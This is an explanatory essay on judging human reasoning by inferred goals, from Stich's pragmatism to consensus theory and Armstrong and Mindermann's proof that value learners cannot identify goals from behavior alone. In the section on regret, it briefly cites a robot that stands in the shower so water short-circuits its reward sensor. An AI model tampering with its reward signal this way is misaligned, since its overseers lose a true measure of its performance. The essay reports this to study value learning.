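# Judging human reasoning by goals that must themselves be inferred

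## What does it mean to judge reasoning by a person's goals?

A reasoning strategy is a regular way of forming beliefs or reaching decisions. A doctor reading a test result follows one, and so does a hiker wondering whether a berry is safe to eat, though neither may be able to describe it. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what makes one strategy better than another. One answer, pragmatic evaluation, is that the better strategy does more to bring about what its user values.

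Anyone who applies this standard has to know what the person values. Observers cannot see goals, so they usually infer them from behavior, and that inference rests on an assumption about how well the person reasons. For example, a driver who passes an exit may have wanted to go further or may have missed the turn. An observer who assumes she is competent will conclude that she wanted to go on, while one who already knows she needed that exit will conclude that she made a mistake. This circularity between judging reasoning and inferring goals is a problem for psychologists who diagnose errors and, more recently, for engineers who want machines to learn what people want.

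### Three standards for good reasoning

The modern debate grew out of experiments by Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists, who began to report in the early 1970s that people break familiar rules of logic and probability on many simple problems. *Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) describes one such problem, which researchers put to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. What is the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease? Almost half the respondents said 95%, and only 18% came close to the right answer, which is about 2%. *Rationality* (Sosis and Bishop, 2013) explains the answer with a count. Of 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, assuming that the test never misses a case. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also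 test positive, so only about one positive result in 51 comes from a sick person.

On one view, the reasoning behind "95%" was wrong because it broke a rule. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how far a piece of evidence should move a probability, and these respondents left out half of the information it requires. The philosopher Edward Stein gave the name "the Standard Picture" to the view that reasoning well means following principles drawn from logic, probability theory and similar fields, regardless of the results.

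Reliabilists judge a reasoning strategy by whether it tends to produce true beliefs and avoid false ones. On this view, ignoring how rare a disease is counts as bad reasoning because it leaves doctors with false beliefs about their patients. Judging reasoning by rules usually gives the same result as judging it by truth, but not always. Sosis and Bishop give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who had excellent grounds for accepting Newton's laws and good grounds for trusting observations of Mercury's orbit that conflicted with those laws. Accepting both breaks a rule of consistency, but a reliabilist may approve because dependable methods produced both beliefs. Conversely, a man who is sure that he is Napoleon can adjust his other beliefs to fit without breaking any rule of probability.

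A pragmatist also judges reasoning by its results, but by whether it gets the reasoner what they want. In the medical case, this depends on what doctors do with their beliefs. Doctors who overestimate the danger may do little damage if a positive test leads to a cheap, harmless pill, but if it leads to major surgery, they will operate on about 50 healthy people for every sick one. Samuels and colleagues see an advantage in judging by results, whether the result is truth or the satisfaction of desires, because it is then clear why anyone should care about reasoning well. Following a rule purely for its own sake has no such obvious appeal.

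### Stich's theory

The philosopher Stephen Stich gave the pragmatic standard its best-known modern form. In *The Fragmentation of Reason*, Stich (1990) treated reasoning as a tool and rejected the usual accounts of what makes it good. In a short précis with the same title, Stich (1991) posed a thought experiment in which a powerful genie offers to change how a person's mind forms and updates beliefs, and describes the consequences of each change. One change would bring more justified beliefs, and another would bring more true ones. Stich asked which offers are worth accepting.

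Stich's answer depends on the distinction between valuing something intrinsically, for its own sake, and valuing it instrumentally, for what it leads to. Most people value money instrumentally. Stich's examples of intrinsic values are health, happiness and the welfare of one's children. His criterion, which Kornblith (1993) quotes at length in *Epistemic Normativity*, ranks whole cognitive systems, meaning all the reasoning strategies a person uses together. The better of two systems is the one more likely to achieve what the person concerned intrinsically values. That person is usually the one who uses the system or might come to use it.

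To compare two systems, Stich proposed computing the expected value of adopting each:

EV(S) = Σ P(o | S) × V(o)

Here S is a cognitive system and o is a possible outcome of adopting it. P(o | S) is the probability of that outcome if a person adopts S, and V(o) is a number for how much she intrinsically values it. The evaluator multiplies each outcome's probability by its value and adds up the products. The system with the larger total is better for that person. The evaluator needs more than her order of preference. If she puts her children's welfare above her own health, the evaluator must also know by how much, in order to weigh a small chance of a great good against a large chance of a modest one.

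Truth and logic count in the formula only if the person values them intrinsically or if they change her chances of getting something else she values. Kornblith objected that people can't work out what serves their goals unless their minds get things right. Solomon (1994), in a review also titled *The Fragmentation of Reason*, found this positive part of the theory sketchy. She noted that Stich said nothing about how to compare intrinsic goals except that it is "no easy task". This is a large gap because the formula can't give a verdict without V.

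### Why truth gets no special place

Two years before the book appeared, Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, still listed true belief among the things that many people care about deeply. He was then criticizing justification. He imagined a foreign culture whose members reason differently from us and have different concepts for praising and criticizing reasoning. Each culture's reasoning meets its own standards, but this doesn't help anyone decide how to reason, because each culture merely inherited those standards.

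In the book he turned the same kind of argument against truth. He assumed that a belief is a brain state, which can be true only if something pairs it with a claim about the world. Stich called this pairing an interpretation function. The ordinary function relies on causal chains between concepts and things, and it pairs the belief "Thales drank water" with a certain ancient sage and with H2O. Another function pairs the last part of the belief with "H2O or XYZ", where XYZ is a different substance. Stich called a belief that is correct under this second function TRUE*, and further functions yield further variants. People use the ordinary function largely through historical and cultural accident. Stich argued that once they see this, most of them will not value true beliefs for their own sake over TRUE* ones. He also denied, on separate grounds, that true beliefs are reliably the most useful.

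Few of Stich's critics accepted the argument. Solomon replied that even if several notions of truth are equally acceptable, it follows only that no single set of beliefs has a monopoly on truth, and a person can admit that and still care about truth. Gilbert Harman objected that the same reasoning would show that people should not care whether their desires come true. Stich (1991), in *Evaluating Cognitive Strategies*, answered that the genie offers to change people's minds, not the world. Applied to desires, the offer would be to make people want whatever they already have, and most people would turn it down. This describes the offer fairly but does not answer Harman's objection. To fill in V, an evaluator has to say what a person's desires are about, which requires pairing brain states with states of affairs, much as in the pairing Stich found arbitrary for beliefs.

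The pragmatic standard does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Solomon observed that the proposal to judge reasoning by health, happiness and other human goals is interesting whether or not truth is also a goal. Someone who values truth for its own sake can include it in V along with everything else.

### Better for whom, where, and than what?

If we judge a reasoning strategy partly by a person's values, the same strategy can get different verdicts for people with different values. *Questioning Stephen Stich's Epistemic Pragmatism* (Labinaz, 2016) quotes Stich as accepting that one cognitive system may be better for him and another better for someone else.

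Circumstances matter as well as values, because the probabilities in the formula depend on where the person is. Sosis and Bishop report that most people reason in line with Bayes' rule on diagnosis problems when the experimenter states the facts as counts of people, but do badly when the same facts are given as percentages. Time pressure can also affect how well people reason. Samuels and colleagues warn that nobody has a principled way to decide which settings should count. An evaluator might consider the environments in which humans evolved, or everyday modern life, or psychology laboratories too, and the choice could change the verdict.

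Finally, a person's reasoning is always compared with an alternative that people could actually use. No human brain could check all of a person's beliefs for consistency, for example, so people can't be criticized for failing to do it. In the passages that Labinaz quotes, Stich held that anyone who criticizes a person's reasoning must be able to name a strategy that is both better and feasible. What counts as feasible depends on the critic's purpose. A teacher planning a school course can recommend strategies that take years of practice to learn, but a safety leaflet has to use ones that readers can learn in a minute.

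Labinaz rightly thinks Stein goes too far in taking this sort of relativism to mean that anything goes. The test is the same for everyone, even though the answers differ, and a strategy can fail it badly. Labinaz objects instead that when two people bring different goals to the same problem, Stich cannot say which available strategy is best. Stich could reply that there is a best strategy for each person and no further question to settle. That reply is consistent, but it means that judging their reasoning depends on finding out what each of them values.

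### The cautious forager

Accuracy and usefulness differ most clearly when one kind of error does far more harm than another. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) takes an example from experiments by John Garcia and co-workers, who gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavor and then a dose of radiation strong enough to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided that flavor, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. Stich conjectured that most illness in wild rats has nothing to do with distinctive food, in which case most of the "beliefs" that rats acquire this way are false. Natural selection could still favor the habit, because the rare correct beliefs save rats' lives. Stich was writing about evolution, but the same reasoning applies to a person's goals.

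Suppose a forager comes across 1,000 mushrooms, 100 of them poisonous. With strategy C, she rejects all the poisonous mushrooms and 300 safe ones. With strategy B, she rejects 90 poisonous mushrooms and only 45 safe ones. Eating a safe mushroom is worth 1 to her, rejecting a mushroom is worth 0, and eating a poisonous one is worth −w.

| | Strategy C | Strategy B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mushrooms eaten | 600 | 855 |
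| Poisonous mushrooms eaten | 0 | 10 |
| Correct judgments | 700 (70%) | 945 (94.5%) |
| Total value | 600 | 855 − 10w |

B is much better if we count correct judgments. On the pragmatic standard, the answer depends on w, the harm of one poisoning measured in meals. B gives her 255 more meals than C but also 10 poisonings, so C is better when 600 is greater than 855 − 10w, that is, when w is greater than 25.5. If the mushrooms cause a mild stomach ache and w is 5, B wins by 805 to 600. If they can kill, w is in the thousands and C wins easily, although it leads her to a wrong judgment three times in ten.

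The best strategy also depends on her surroundings. Suppose the same forager, with w still at 100, moves to a forest where only 10 mushrooms in 1,000 are poisonous, and each strategy keeps its error rates. With C she now eats 660 safe mushrooms and no poisonous ones. With B she eats about 940 safe mushrooms and one poisonous one, for a total of about 840. So B is now better for her, although C was better in the first forest and her values haven't changed. A perfect strategy, which would reject only the poisonous mushrooms, would beat both in either forest. But if no human eye can tell the mushrooms apart that well, that strategy isn't feasible, and C can't be criticized for falling short of it.

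The payoffs in this example make up what computer scientists call a reward function, which states goals numerically by giving each action in each situation a score. The forager's policy is a full description of what she does in every situation. An observer can see her policy but not w, and so can a value learner, a system that infers what a person wants, usually from behavior, in order to act on it. Suppose a value learner records a forager in the first forest who throws away 400 mushrooms out of 1,000, 300 of them good. She may dread poison and be reasoning well, or she may mind a poisoning no more than a few missed meals and be following a rule that is far too cautious for her purposes.

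## Where is the circle, and is it vicious?

The difficulty with the cautious forager follows from four claims, each of them plausible:

1. To judge a person's reasoning strategy by her goals, an evaluator must know what she intrinsically values and how strongly.
2. The evaluator can't see her values, so he infers them from her behavior.
3. People with different values can behave identically if they also differ in how well they pursue those values. To infer values from behavior, the evaluator must therefore assume something about how well she turns goals into behavior.
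4. An assumption about how well she turns goals into behavior is already a judgment of her reasoning.

Labinaz describes the pragmatist's job as identifying a person's goals and then working out which strategies serve them best. An evaluator who has only behavior to go on can't follow that order, because he needs some view of the person's strategies to identify the goals, and that view is already part of his verdict.

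In the forager's first forest, strategy C serves her better than the less cautious strategy B if w, the harm of one poisoning measured in meals, is above 25.5. If an observer sees her choose C over B, what he learns about w depends on what he assumes about her.

| Assumption about her reasoning | What her use of C then shows | Verdict on her use of C |
|---|---|---|
| She picks the strategy that serves her better | w is above 25.5 | Good reasoning |
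| She gives poisonings ten times the weight they really have for her | w is above 2.55 | Overcautious if w is below 25.5, otherwise good |
| She picks the strategy that serves her worse | w is below 25.5 | Bad reasoning |

The circle is vicious for an observer who assumes that she picks the better strategy, because he will approve of whichever one she uses. If she had used B, he would have concluded that w was below 25.5 and approved of that too. The observer who assumes a tenfold exaggeration is better off, since he still has to find out whether the bias led her to the worse strategy, but he needs a source for the figure of ten.

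We also don't know what she believes. Suppose she minds a poisoning only as much as five missed meals but wrongly believes that half the mushrooms are poisonous. C is then better whenever w is above about 2.8, so her choice is sensible given her beliefs. Stich made a similar concession to the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen when replying to his critics, accepting that people who seem to reason badly in an experiment may have understood the question differently from the experimenter or added premises of their own.

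The fourth claim is the easiest to resist, because an assumption about how well the forager reasons in general is not yet a verdict on C. If the observer had watched her bargain at a market, where he knew what she wanted, and found that she rarely made mistakes, he could assume that she is competent in the forest too. He might later revise that assumption in light of other evidence. This is reasonable, but it requires that he learned her goals at the market by some other means.

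Two other problems resemble this one closely enough that an answer to either can look like an answer to it.

### Using a mind to check itself

Anyone who evaluates human reasoning does so with a human mind. Stich devoted a section of *The Fragmentation of Reason* to the charge of circularity, which philosophers also raise against theories very different from his. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* calls an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. For example, a man argues this way if he defends his memory by recalling how often it has been right. Most people feel that something is wrong with this, partly because a bad memory could pass the same test. The philosopher William Alston argued that we cannot justify our trust in perception, memory or reasoning without relying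 on them. An essay in *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* objects that accepting such arguments creates more problems than Alston thought.

If this circularity is a problem, it is not only a problem for pragmatists. Reliabilists also have to use their own minds to find out which beliefs are true, and people who check reasoning against the rules of logic have to use theirs. Using human reasoning to evaluate itself also doesn't guarantee a favorable result. Psychologists, for example, used ordinary human reasoning to discover that it goes wrong on the medical problem.

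Kornblith thinks the pragmatist is in deeper trouble. He imagines people whose minds serve happiness instead of truth choosing between two toasters. They must predict what each toaster will do, decide how much they value the results, and do some arithmetic. At every stage, he argues, they will believe whatever they would be happiest believing, even about what they value. This is unfair to Stich, whose formula counts everything that happens to a person after she adopts a way of thinking. Wishful thinking would score poorly because it would leave her with bad toasters and much else that she didn't want. Kornblith is harder to answer when he adds that a person who exchanges an accurate mind for a less accurate one that serves her better can't trust it to tell her later whether the exchange was worthwhile. A pragmatist would have to count that as a disadvantage of the exchange and do the calculation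 beforehand.

Even people who have made no such exchange can be wrong about their own values. In a 1992 talk that Solomon mentions, Kahneman presented experimental work indicating that people misjudge how much good a future outcome will do them.

In his 1988 paper, Stich agreed that justification has to end somewhere and argued that it ends in what people value. We can test our standards of good reasoning by asking whether they bring happiness, power over nature, accurate predictions or true beliefs. If someone asks why those things matter, the only answer is that people value them. An evaluator who is wrong about what people value therefore has no deeper standard that would expose the error.

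The estimation problem would remain even if nobody doubted the evaluator's reasoning. A flawless reasoner who knew every fact about mushrooms still couldn't tell from watching the forager whether she dreads poison or follows a bad rule. If a reliable source told him the exact value of w, he could compare C with B by arithmetic. He would no longer have to infer the forager's goals from her behavior, though a skeptic could still ask why he trusts his arithmetic.

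### If goals are only interpretations

Some philosophers hold that a creature has goals only if it is roughly rational. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, explains Daniel Dennett's version of this view using his example of a chess computer. We can predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits, from its program, or from what a good player would do in its position. Dennett calls anything whose behavior we can usefully predict by assuming that it is rational an intentional system, and he sets aside whether it "really" has beliefs and desires. To describe such a system, we credit it with the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs. We then expect it to act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Donald Davidson similarly argued that an interpreter can't make sense of people without finding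 them largely consistent and largely right.

These views link rationality to what goals are, whereas the estimation problem concerns our evidence about them. That problem can arise even for someone who thinks goals are definite states hidden inside a person. Dennett illustrates the difference with two robots, Ruth and Sally, that both act just as a woman called Mary would. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally runs a quite different one that produces the same actions. Dennett credits all three with the same beliefs and desires because the same description predicts what each will do. Someone who thinks desires are inner states could reply that Sally's may be different and that we should look inside her to find out.

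If Dennett is right that there is no fact about a person's goals beyond the best interpretation of what she does, the implications for the forager depend on what makes an interpretation the best.

If an interpretation is better when it makes a person more rational, then the forager dreads poison, because that reading makes sense of what she does. This removes the circle, but the observer can no longer discover that she reasons well, because he chose her goals to make her rational. He can still find mistakes, but only as lapses in someone whose behavior otherwise fits those goals. For example, she might throw away doubtful mushrooms in the forest but happily eat equally doubtful ones from a market stall.

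By contrast, an observer who follows Dennett's rule about biological needs will say that the forager ought to fear mushrooms that can kill her and ought not to fear a mild stomach ache very much. C would then be good reasoning if the mushrooms are deadly and a mistake if they are not. This allows for real errors, but only because the observer has chosen the forager's goals, and Stich's standard is supposed to use the values she actually has.

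If fit with behavior is all that counts, the two readings of the forager are equally good and neither is the correct one. A value learner would then have nothing more to discover about her, but it would still have to decide whether to recommend B. On one reading, recommending B is useful advice that brings her more meals, while on the other it exposes her to poisonings she very much wants to avoid.

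Stich thought Dennett's idea would be better if it dropped its ideal of rationality and allowed claims about inner states. If he was right, a person's goals are facts that an observer can get wrong, and the observer needs a method for identifying them correctly.

### Marking an exam without the answers

An inquiry can still succeed when two unknowns depend on each other. An examiner who has the answer key can score the candidates, and one who knows how good the candidates are can work out most of the key from their answers. *Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) shows how an examiner who has neither can estimate both. The method is meant for researchers such as anthropologists, who ask members of a culture yes-or-no questions without knowing the right answers, but who do know how often each pair of informants agreed.

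In the simplest version of the model, an informant knows the answer to a question with probability D, her competence, and otherwise guesses as if by tossing a coin. Two informants are sure to agree when both know the answer, and they agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. Their expected rate of agreement is therefore

(1 + D₁ × D₂) / 2

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 77% of the questions, Ana and Cleo on 72.5%, and Ben and Cleo on 65%. The formula gives 0.54 for Ana's competence multiplied by Ben's, 0.45 for Ana's multiplied by Cleo's, and 0.30 for Ben's multiplied by Cleo's. Only one set of positive numbers fits all three: 0.9 for Ana, 0.6 for Ben and 0.5 for Cleo. Without knowing any of the answers, the examiner can work out that, including lucky guesses, Ana must be right on 95% of the questions, Ben on 80% and Cleo on 75%.

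He can now infer the answers. Suppose Ana says yes to a question, and Ben and Cleo say no. The odds of a correct answer are 19 to 1 for Ana, 4 to 1 for Ben and 3 to 1 for Cleo. Ben's and Cleo's odds multiply to 12 to 1, which is less than Ana's, so yes is more likely to be correct even though most of the informants said no.

The method works well when its assumptions hold. Batchelder and Romney simulated groups of ten informants answering 50 questions, and the average estimates of competence came within 0.02 of the true values. In another test they describe, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge, and the method accurately reconstructed the real key, which the researchers had. Small groups are often enough. An examiner who knows that average competence is 0.5 needs 17 informants to settle 95% of the questions with 95% confidence, but only four if it is 0.9.

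The examiner's estimate of the key depends on his estimate of the informants' competence, but the circle isn't vicious, because their answers could have given a different result. If all three had been guessing, each pair would have agreed about half the time, and he would have estimated their competence at near zero.

He does need four assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, and it is the same for every informant.
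- Informants make their errors independently, so that one person's mistake on a question doesn't make another's more likely.
- All the questions are equally hard for a given informant.
- Informants do better than chance.

Batchelder and Romney proved that without the assumption about chance, the data determine the key only up to a complete reversal. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each gave the wrong answer exactly as often as they now give the right one, they would agree with one another as often as before. The examiner would see the same data, but every yes in the true key would be a no. He has to rule out this reversal before he starts, usually by assuming that most of his informants do better than chance. That assumption is a modest judgment of their competence, which few people would dispute.

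An examiner can partly check the other assumptions against the data. Batchelder and Romney divided 40 of the students into ten groups of four and found that the simple model did not fit the pattern of agreement well in two groups. In one of those groups, two ways of estimating the key gave different results for 9 of the 40 answers, because they produced quite different combinations of key and competence.

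### When the key is a person's goals

Suppose we judge a person's competence by how skillfully she pursues her goals, instead of by an answer key. The first assumption to fail is that the same key applies to everyone. Ana and Ben were answering the same question, but two foragers who treat mushrooms differently may simply want different things.

How badly it fails depends on how much people's values overlap. In the 1988 paper, Stich expected some values to be widespread because they have biological roots, others to vary between societies, and others to be unique to one person. Kornblith doubted that anyone could make a plausible case for even one goal that all humans share. But an observer doesn't need a universal goal. If he studies foragers from one village and has reason to think they fear poison about equally, he can use the same value of w for all of them.

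He then needs their errors to be independent, but errors of reasoning often aren't. Labinaz quotes the philosopher Nenad Miščević's observation that people of different ages and education tend to give the same wrong answers to the best-known reasoning problems. An examiner who relied on agreement could easily take a common mistake for the truth. If every forager in the village learned an overcautious rule from the same grandmother, their agreement would look like competence.

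The observer could instead compare people who reason in different ways, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Labinaz describes experiments by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues, who found that Westerners tend to detach an object from its setting and apply rules to it, while East Asians pay more attention to context and relationships. But people from distant cultures are also more likely to have different goals, which makes it less likely that the observer can judge their reasoning by the same standard.

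He could also study one person and treat each of her choices as a separate informant about her goals. Her goals may well stay the same from one mushroom to the next, which gives him a single key. But her reasoning strategy also stays the same. If her rule is too cautious, it is too cautious every time, so her 1,000 decisions about mushrooms are closer to one informant giving the same answer 1,000 times than to 1,000 informants.

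The assumption of equal difficulty causes less trouble. People pursue some goals more skillfully than others, just as they find some questions easier, but Batchelder and Romney outlined an extension of their model that gives each question its own level of difficulty.

People probably do pursue their goals better than chance, but in the forager's case this assumption doesn't rule out any value of w. If she had thrown away 400 of the 1,000 mushrooms at random, she would have eaten about 540 good ones and 60 poisonous ones. With C she eats 600 good ones and no poisonous ones, which is better for her whether a poisoning would kill her or only make her briefly ill. The assumption was more useful in the exam, where it left the examiner with one key out of two.

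The observer might learn more by following her to the second forest, where poisonous mushrooms are rarer. There C is better than B only if w is above about 280. Suppose she switches to B. An observer who assumes that she picks the better strategy will now place w between 25.5 and about 280. One who assumes that she exaggerates the harm of poison tenfold will place it between 2.55 and about 28. Both assumptions fit her behavior in the two forests equally well. Further forests would narrow both ranges, but the estimates would still differ by a factor of ten. Computer scientists have proved a far more general result of this kind.

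## Can behavior reveal both what people want and how well they reason?

Suppose a woman eats in the same cafeteria every day and picks lunch A over lunch B 80% of the time. To work out how much she prefers A, an observer has to assume something about how reliably she picks the lunch she prefers. Economists and computer scientists often assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often, but not always. The usual formula is

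ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (V(A) − V(B))

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that she picks each lunch, and V(A) and V(B) are the values of the lunches to her. β (beta) measures her reliability. If β is 0, she picks at random. If it is large, she almost never picks the worse lunch, and if it is negative, she picks the worse lunch more often than the better one. She picks A four times as often as B, so the left side is ln 4, or about 1.386. Her choices determine the product of β and the difference in value, but not either one separately.

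| Assumed β | Lunch she prefers | Difference in value | Share of choices that are mistakes | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.693 | 20% | 0.139 |
| 1 | A | 1.386 | 20% | 0.277 |
| −1 | B | 1.386 | 80% | 1.109 |

If β is 1, she prefers A and makes a mistake one day in five. If β is −1, she prefers B, makes a mistake four days in five and loses four times as much on average. Watching another thousand lunches would only give a more precise estimate of the 80%. This is an example of non-identifiability, where different hypotheses predict exactly the same data, so more of the same data can't distinguish them.

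Whether β is 1 or 2 matters less than whether it is positive or negative, because changing the sign reverses every preference. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity about size in games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational one with a lot at stake. But if β is the same for all of a person's choices, its size only affects the units in which preference strength is measured. Suppose the woman also picks soup over salad 16 times out of 17. Since ln 16 is twice ln 4, she prefers soup to salad twice as strongly as she prefers A to B, whether β is 1 or 2.

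People may also be more reliable in some choices than in others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studied this problem in chatbot training, where companies ask people to choose the better of two answers. In Xing's model, attention can vary between comparisons, and people can have defaults, such as choosing whatever they see first. Xing proved that any set of values can then fit the choices if paired with suitable defaults. For example, the woman in the cafeteria may slightly prefer B but have a strong habit of taking the first dish on the counter.

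If she has no such habits and β is never negative, the lunch she picks more often is the one she prefers. Even then, uneven attention can mislead an observer who ranks several options. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People who pay close attention only when comparing B with C might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. They choose the better option most of the time in every pair, yet the standard statistical model, which assumes equal attention, ranks B above A because B beat C by much more than A did.

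If people value options on a single scale and pay equal attention throughout, the log odds that they choose A over C should equal the log odds that they choose A over B plus the log odds that they choose B over C. Xing found that votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, depart from this rule by more than sampling noise can explain. Uneven attention would produce such departures, but differences in voters' tastes could too.

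### Any goals fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without assuming anything about how people err. In their model, a person moves through a series of situations and takes one of a limited number of actions in each. Her reward function assigns scores between −1 and 1. Her planner, which contains all her skill and biases, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it covers what she would do even with goals she doesn't have.

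A planner and a reward function form a compatible planner-reward pair if together they produce the policy the observer sees. The forager's strategy C, for example, could come from a great dread of poison and good reasoning, or from a mild dislike of poison and bad reasoning.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the value learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise, so it could learn nothing more by observing her. They wrote the proofs for policies without randomness or memory, but the results also apply to people who learn, because the description of a situation can include everything that happened before it.

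Theorem 1 then states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. For instance, the forager may want above all to be poisoned, and have a planner that makes her use strategy C whatever she wants.

The second half of the theorem is that any planner able to produce the observed policy does so for some reward function. An observer can therefore start with almost any view of how well the forager reasons and find goals that make that view consistent with its behavior.

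Assigning probabilities to the possibilities doesn't avoid the problem. To calculate how likely a policy is given certain goals, a value learner has to average over the planners the person might have. This requires a starting probability for each planner, which can't be derived from the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

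*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates the result as the claim that a planner and a reward function together contain strictly more information than the policy they produce. The paper also assumes that anyone who knew the planner and the policy could deduce the reward function. This is true only if the planner responds differently to different reward functions, and the planner in the proof of Theorem 1 responds the same way to all of them.

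### What a mistake about goals can cost

Regret is the value lost, by a person's own reward function, compared with acting optimally. A value learner acting for a person can cause regret by pursuing the wrong goals. To show how much, Armstrong and Mindermann used a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, in which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied robots whose reward signal may be wrong. One example is a house robot that stands in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. They proved that if there is no limit on how the signal could be wrong, no policy can guarantee a regret smaller than half of the worst possible regret.

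A small example shows why. A machine has to serve a woman ten drinks, each of them tea or coffee. She values one kind at 1 point and the other at 0, but the machine doesn't know which. Each drink of the wrong kind loses a point, so the worst possible loss is ten. Serving seven teas and three coffees loses three points if she likes tea and seven if she likes coffee. The two possible losses add up to ten for every mix, so one of them is always at least five.

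The general proof pairs every reward function with its negative. A policy loses under one whatever it gains under the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy could do. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with two states, where an agent that doesn't know which state is valuable can do no better than alternate between them. It loses half the attainable value whichever state is the valuable one.

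This bound describes the worst case, which may be very unlikely. If the machine assigns a 90% probability to the woman liking tea, its expected loss from serving ten teas is only one point. That confidence would be reasonable given good evidence about her tastes, but by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, her past choices of drink are not enough without an assumption about her planner.

### Regret as a grade for reasoning

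Regret also measures how well a person serves her own goals, so it is a form of pragmatic evaluation. Her reward function takes the place of V, the intrinsic values in Stich's formula, and the less value her policy loses, the better its grade. The main difference from Stich's standard is that regret compares her with a perfect agent instead of with strategies that people could actually use. If one poisoning is as bad for the forager as losing 100 meals, strategy C scores 600 points and a perfect strategy would score 900, so her regret is 300 even if no person could see well enough to do better. Both standards need her reward function, so her grade depends on which compatible pair the observer accepts.

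Armstrong and Mindermann constructed three pairs, each made up of a goal and a way of reasoning, that fit any policy. They call these pairs degenerate because nobody would accept them as accounts of a real person.

| Her goals | Her planner | Her regret |
|---|---|---|
| Every action is worth 0 | Follows her actual policy whatever her goals are | 0 |
| The action she actually takes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate score | 0 |
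| The action she actually takes is worth −1 and any other is worth 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate score | 1 at every step |

All three pairs predict the same behavior. If the woman has no goals, she can't fail to achieve them. If her only goal is to act as she does, she achieves it perfectly. If she hates everything she does, she makes a mistake every time she acts. An observer who is free to choose among these pairs can therefore judge her reasoning to be perfect or as bad as possible without changing any prediction about what she does.

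A more troubling rival to a believable pair is its exact reverse, in which every score in the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever it receives. The two changes cancel, so the behavior stays the same. A forager who dreads poison and avoids it skillfully behaves just like one who wants poison and is hopeless at finding it. By the argument about tea and coffee, the two regrets add up to the full gap between the best and worst possible results, so the better someone seems to reason on one reading, the worse they seem to reason on the other. In the cafeteria, the woman's average losses of 0.277 and 1.109 add up to 1.386, the full difference in value between the lunches.

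### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists can also invent absurd theories that fit all their data, but they usually prefer the simplest one that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Their Proposition 7 states that the three degenerate pairs are among the simplest pairs that fit a person's behavior. The proof starts with a program that produces the simplest compatible pair. A short addition makes the program apply the planner to the reward function to get the policy. Another short addition turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by giving a score of 1 to whatever action the policy selects and 0 to everything else. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.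 Proposition 8 states that the reverse of any pair is about as simple as the original, because reversing it takes only two changes of sign.

Both proofs are sound, but they depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if these additions never lengthen a program by more than some small amount, c. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since picking the highest-scoring action takes only a short loop. But someone could invent a language in which a single character stands for the believable account of humans and every other account needs an enormous program. No agreed definition excludes such languages, so which ones are reasonable and how small c has to be are matters of judgment.

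A small difference in simplicity can also make a large difference in probability. One standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves a pair's probability for each extra binary digit in its program, so a pair that needs ten extra digits is 1,024 times less probable. If the believable pair were the simplest, a value learner could assign it a much higher probability than the degenerate pairs, and perhaps than the pair's own reverse. Occam's razor fails badly only if the believable pair is much more complicated than its rivals.

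Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that a believable account of a person's goals and reasoning is more complex than the simplest accounts that fit the same behavior. They support this with informal arguments. One is that human biases are very intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable model of how people reason has to specify the size of this bias for every product and every person. They add that people disagree about what is rational, so any particular account of someone's biases contains many arbitrary choices. They also note that thinkers have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

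These arguments are weaker than they look. They show that a believable pair is complicated, but human behavior is complicated too. Any program that reproduces the behavior has to get the prices of chocolate and wine right. If people pursue goals with biased methods, storing the goals and the biases may be the shortest way to reproduce their behavior. Similarly, physicists could replace all their laws with one long law listing everything that ever happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

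A defender of the conjecture can reply that a believable pair must not only reproduce a person's behavior but also determine how far each action falls short of her goals. If no short program can compute this from her behavior, the believable pair contains extra information and must be longer than the degenerate ones. This reasoning is correct, but it leaves open whether such a program exists. People have long failed to find one, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, since nobody has found a short program for human behavior either. The shortest program for human behavior might also have no parts that correspond to a planner and a reward function.

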